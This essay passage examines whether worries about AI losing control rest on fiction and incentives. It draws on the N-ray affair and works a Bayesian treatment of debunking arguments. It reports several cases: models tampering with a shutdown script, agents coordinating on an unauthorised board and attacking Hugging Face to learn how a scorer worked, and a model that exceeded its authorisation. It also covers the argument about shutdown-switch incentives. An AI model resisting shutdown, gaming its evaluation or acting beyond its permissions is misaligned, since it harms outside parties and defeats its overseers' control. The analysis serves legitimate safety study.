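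Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this objection in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019). They argued that animals fight for survival and dominance because evolution gave them the drive to, and that AI has no such history. The objection is strong against Turing's Manchester lecture, in which he gives no reason why machines would take control, but much weaker against Wiener's example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner without wanting anything.

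We can test how far a warning depends on the habit by restating it without any human feelings and checking whether it still holds. An argument by Nate Soares and colleagues, which Burden and colleagues summarise, holds up well. Suppose a machine chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score, and its designers must decide what score it gets if someone presses its off switch.

- If the score for being switched off is lower than the machine expects from carrying on, it has a reason to prevent the switch from being pressed.
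- If the score is higher, it has a reason to behave so badly that somebody presses the switch.
- If the designers adjust the score so that the machine is always indifferent, it has a reason to take large gambles. When a gamble fails, it can get itself switched off and lose nothing.

No step in this argument mentions fear or ambition, and a reader who had never heard of *Frankenstein* could check it. But it assumes a machine that chooses whatever maximises a score. Economists devised that model as a simplified picture of people, so the argument may still rest on an assumption about people. Only tests can show whether real systems behave this way.

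The same habit can also make people too calm. Someone who has noticed that wise people tend to be kind may expect a very intelligent machine to be kind too. Bostrom argues against this expectation with his *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at predicting and planning, can go with almost any goal. If he is right, a brilliant machine could pursue an aim that no sane person would care about.

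### Rewards for alarm

Rewards can spread an error even when everyone is sincere. Blondlot received a prize of 50,000 gold francs during the N-ray affair. The Nancy newspapers were jubilant, and one paper's science correspondent was an assistant in his laboratory. APS's *September 1904* adds a national motive, since a German had discovered X-rays and N-rays seemed to give France a discovery of its own.

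Warnings about AI bring rewards too. Predictions of extinction get more attention than predictions of modest trouble, foundations have paid for research on the danger, and a company can promote its product by calling it dangerously powerful. These incentives have operated mostly since about 2014. They can't explain Wiener's 1949 essay, which he abandoned unpublished, or a sentence Good wrote in a technical report for IBM.

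In recent decades, the rewards have probably affected whom the public hears more than what each researcher believes, because journalists can choose to call the people with the most alarming opinions.

### Shared causes of calm

Everything in the last three sections also applies to people who dismiss the concern. AI researchers have given their careers to the field, many own shares in the companies that employ them, and few people like to think that their life's work may do terrible harm. AI researchers in the 1990s also had a reason to stay quiet, because anyone who talked about machines taking over risked looking foolish to colleagues.

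Experience with the subject can also mislead people in ways that have less to do with self-interest. Programmers spend most of the day with software that fails at simple things, so the idea that it might outwit anyone seems remote. That impression is accurate for the software they work with but may be a poor guide to software ten years later. Older researchers also remember promises of thinking machines that were never fulfilled.

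Even stories about dangerous AI can make people less worried about it. A reader who has seen films about murderous computers may think an argument that AI is dangerous sounds like a film plot, and reject it before he gets to the reasons. *The Terminator* could therefore have made some people believe in the danger too easily and others dismiss it too easily. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

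The N-ray affair shows the danger of deciding such questions by motive. French physicists had a patriotic reason to see the rays and German physicists had an equally patriotic reason not to, but the Germans were right because the rays did not exist.

### What an explanation of a belief can show

Philosophers call this a *debunking* argument. It explains why people hold a belief in a way that doesn't depend on the belief being true. The standard reply is that inferring from such an explanation that the belief is false commits the genetic fallacy.

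The reply is right, but it doesn't restore the believer's evidence. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If a man learns that his belief came from the pill, he should look up who won, because his conviction is no guide either way. His discovery doesn't show that Napoleon won.

The likelihood ratio shows how much evidence such an explanation removes. In the earlier example, a thinker raised the alarm with probability 0.6 if the concern was sound and 0.3 if it was not, a ratio of 2. Suppose now that stories alone would alarm half of all thinkers whatever the truth, and that the other half respond to the argument as before. The probability of an alarm is then

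- if the concern is sound: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80
- if it is not: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

The ratio falls to 1.23. Five such alarms raise a reader's confidence from 10 percent to 24 percent, whereas five of the original kind raised it to 78 percent. If stories would alarm everybody, the ratio is 1 and her confidence stays at 10 percent. Even a complete explanation of the alarms never lowers her confidence below that starting point.

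The same calculation applies to calm opinions. If a stake in the field would keep half of all researchers calm whatever the truth, the ratio for a calm opinion rises from 0.57 to 0.82, and the opinion loses more than half its force as reassurance.

A debunker therefore has to show that the cause acted on these people and that it would have led them to the same belief even if the belief were false. Wood showed both for the observers in Nancy when he removed the prism and they kept reporting the same readings. Nobody has shown both for the control concern. Critics have found causes that could have produced it, including, in Turing's case, a novel he named himself, but they have not shown that Wiener would have written the same article if machines had been unable to follow instructions literally.

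### Direct tests

The dispute over N-rays ended when experimenters changed the supposed cause and checked whether the effect changed too. Wood wanted the two sides to run such tests together. He pointed out that Victor Crémieu and Harold Pender had used joint experiments the year before to settle their disagreement about another electrical effect.

One dispute over AI has partly followed this pattern. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had interfered with a script meant to shut them down while they worked through a list of problems. This looked like the self-preservation that Omohundro had predicted. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They repeated the test, stating plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered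 more than finishing the problems, and the interference stopped. Palisade then tried further wordings and found that some models still interfered under clear instructions. The wording of the task therefore partly explains the first result, but confusion does not seem to explain all of it.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on the four claims very unequally.

#### Surpassing

This claim has the most support. In 1950 Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views about thinking machines. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were outperforming most specialists on demanding tests in mathematics and programming, and they had improved faster than many experts expected. These results depend little on stories or human motives, because a proof is either correct or incorrect. But they do not yet show that machines exceed people at everything that matters for control.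 AI companies say that people still set their research direction, and a system that excels in an exam may do much worse on a long, messy project.

#### Goal mismatch

The clearest recent case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

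A system that attacks an outside company to learn how it will be graded is pursuing the score rather than what the score was meant to measure, like Russell and Norvig's cleaning robot. The 700 participants ran on one company's models and could read one another's messages, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 700. METR also had to infer a motive from what the agents did and wrote, so it may have seen a motive that wasn't there, as Heider and Simmel's subjects did. A test in Wood's style would repeat the exercise but give the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. If METR is right, the agents should then stop attacking the company.

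OpenAI has since run into a related problem. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Holding back a product means giving up revenue, so this is testimony against the company's own interest, but outsiders have not been able to repeat the tests.

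#### Failed correction

The evidence here is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. This closely matches Wiener's warning that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. But OpenAI then contained the agents, and in the second case it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, so correction did not fail permanently in either case.

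In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intend, as low. This is consistent with the METR report, because AI systems can misbehave and still pose little risk if they are too limited or too closely watched to do lasting damage. Anthropic benefits from a reassuring answer, but it also knows things about its models that outsiders don't, so its rating deserves some weight for present systems. It is weak evidence about systems that could hide their behaviour from the people rating them.

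#### Catastrophe

These incidents don't show that humanity could lose control of its future, because they involved particular systems and caused damage that people could find and repair. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against the claim, which concerns more capable machines. N-rays were easier to refute because Blondlot said he was already detecting them on his screen.

Researchers can still test what would have to happen first. They can check whether a model that learns it will be replaced tries to copy itself elsewhere, whether it behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching, and whether people notice in time. Suppose sceptics and worried researchers ran these tests together, and the models couldn't tell they were being tested. If increasingly capable models kept passing, confidence in the claim ought to fall.
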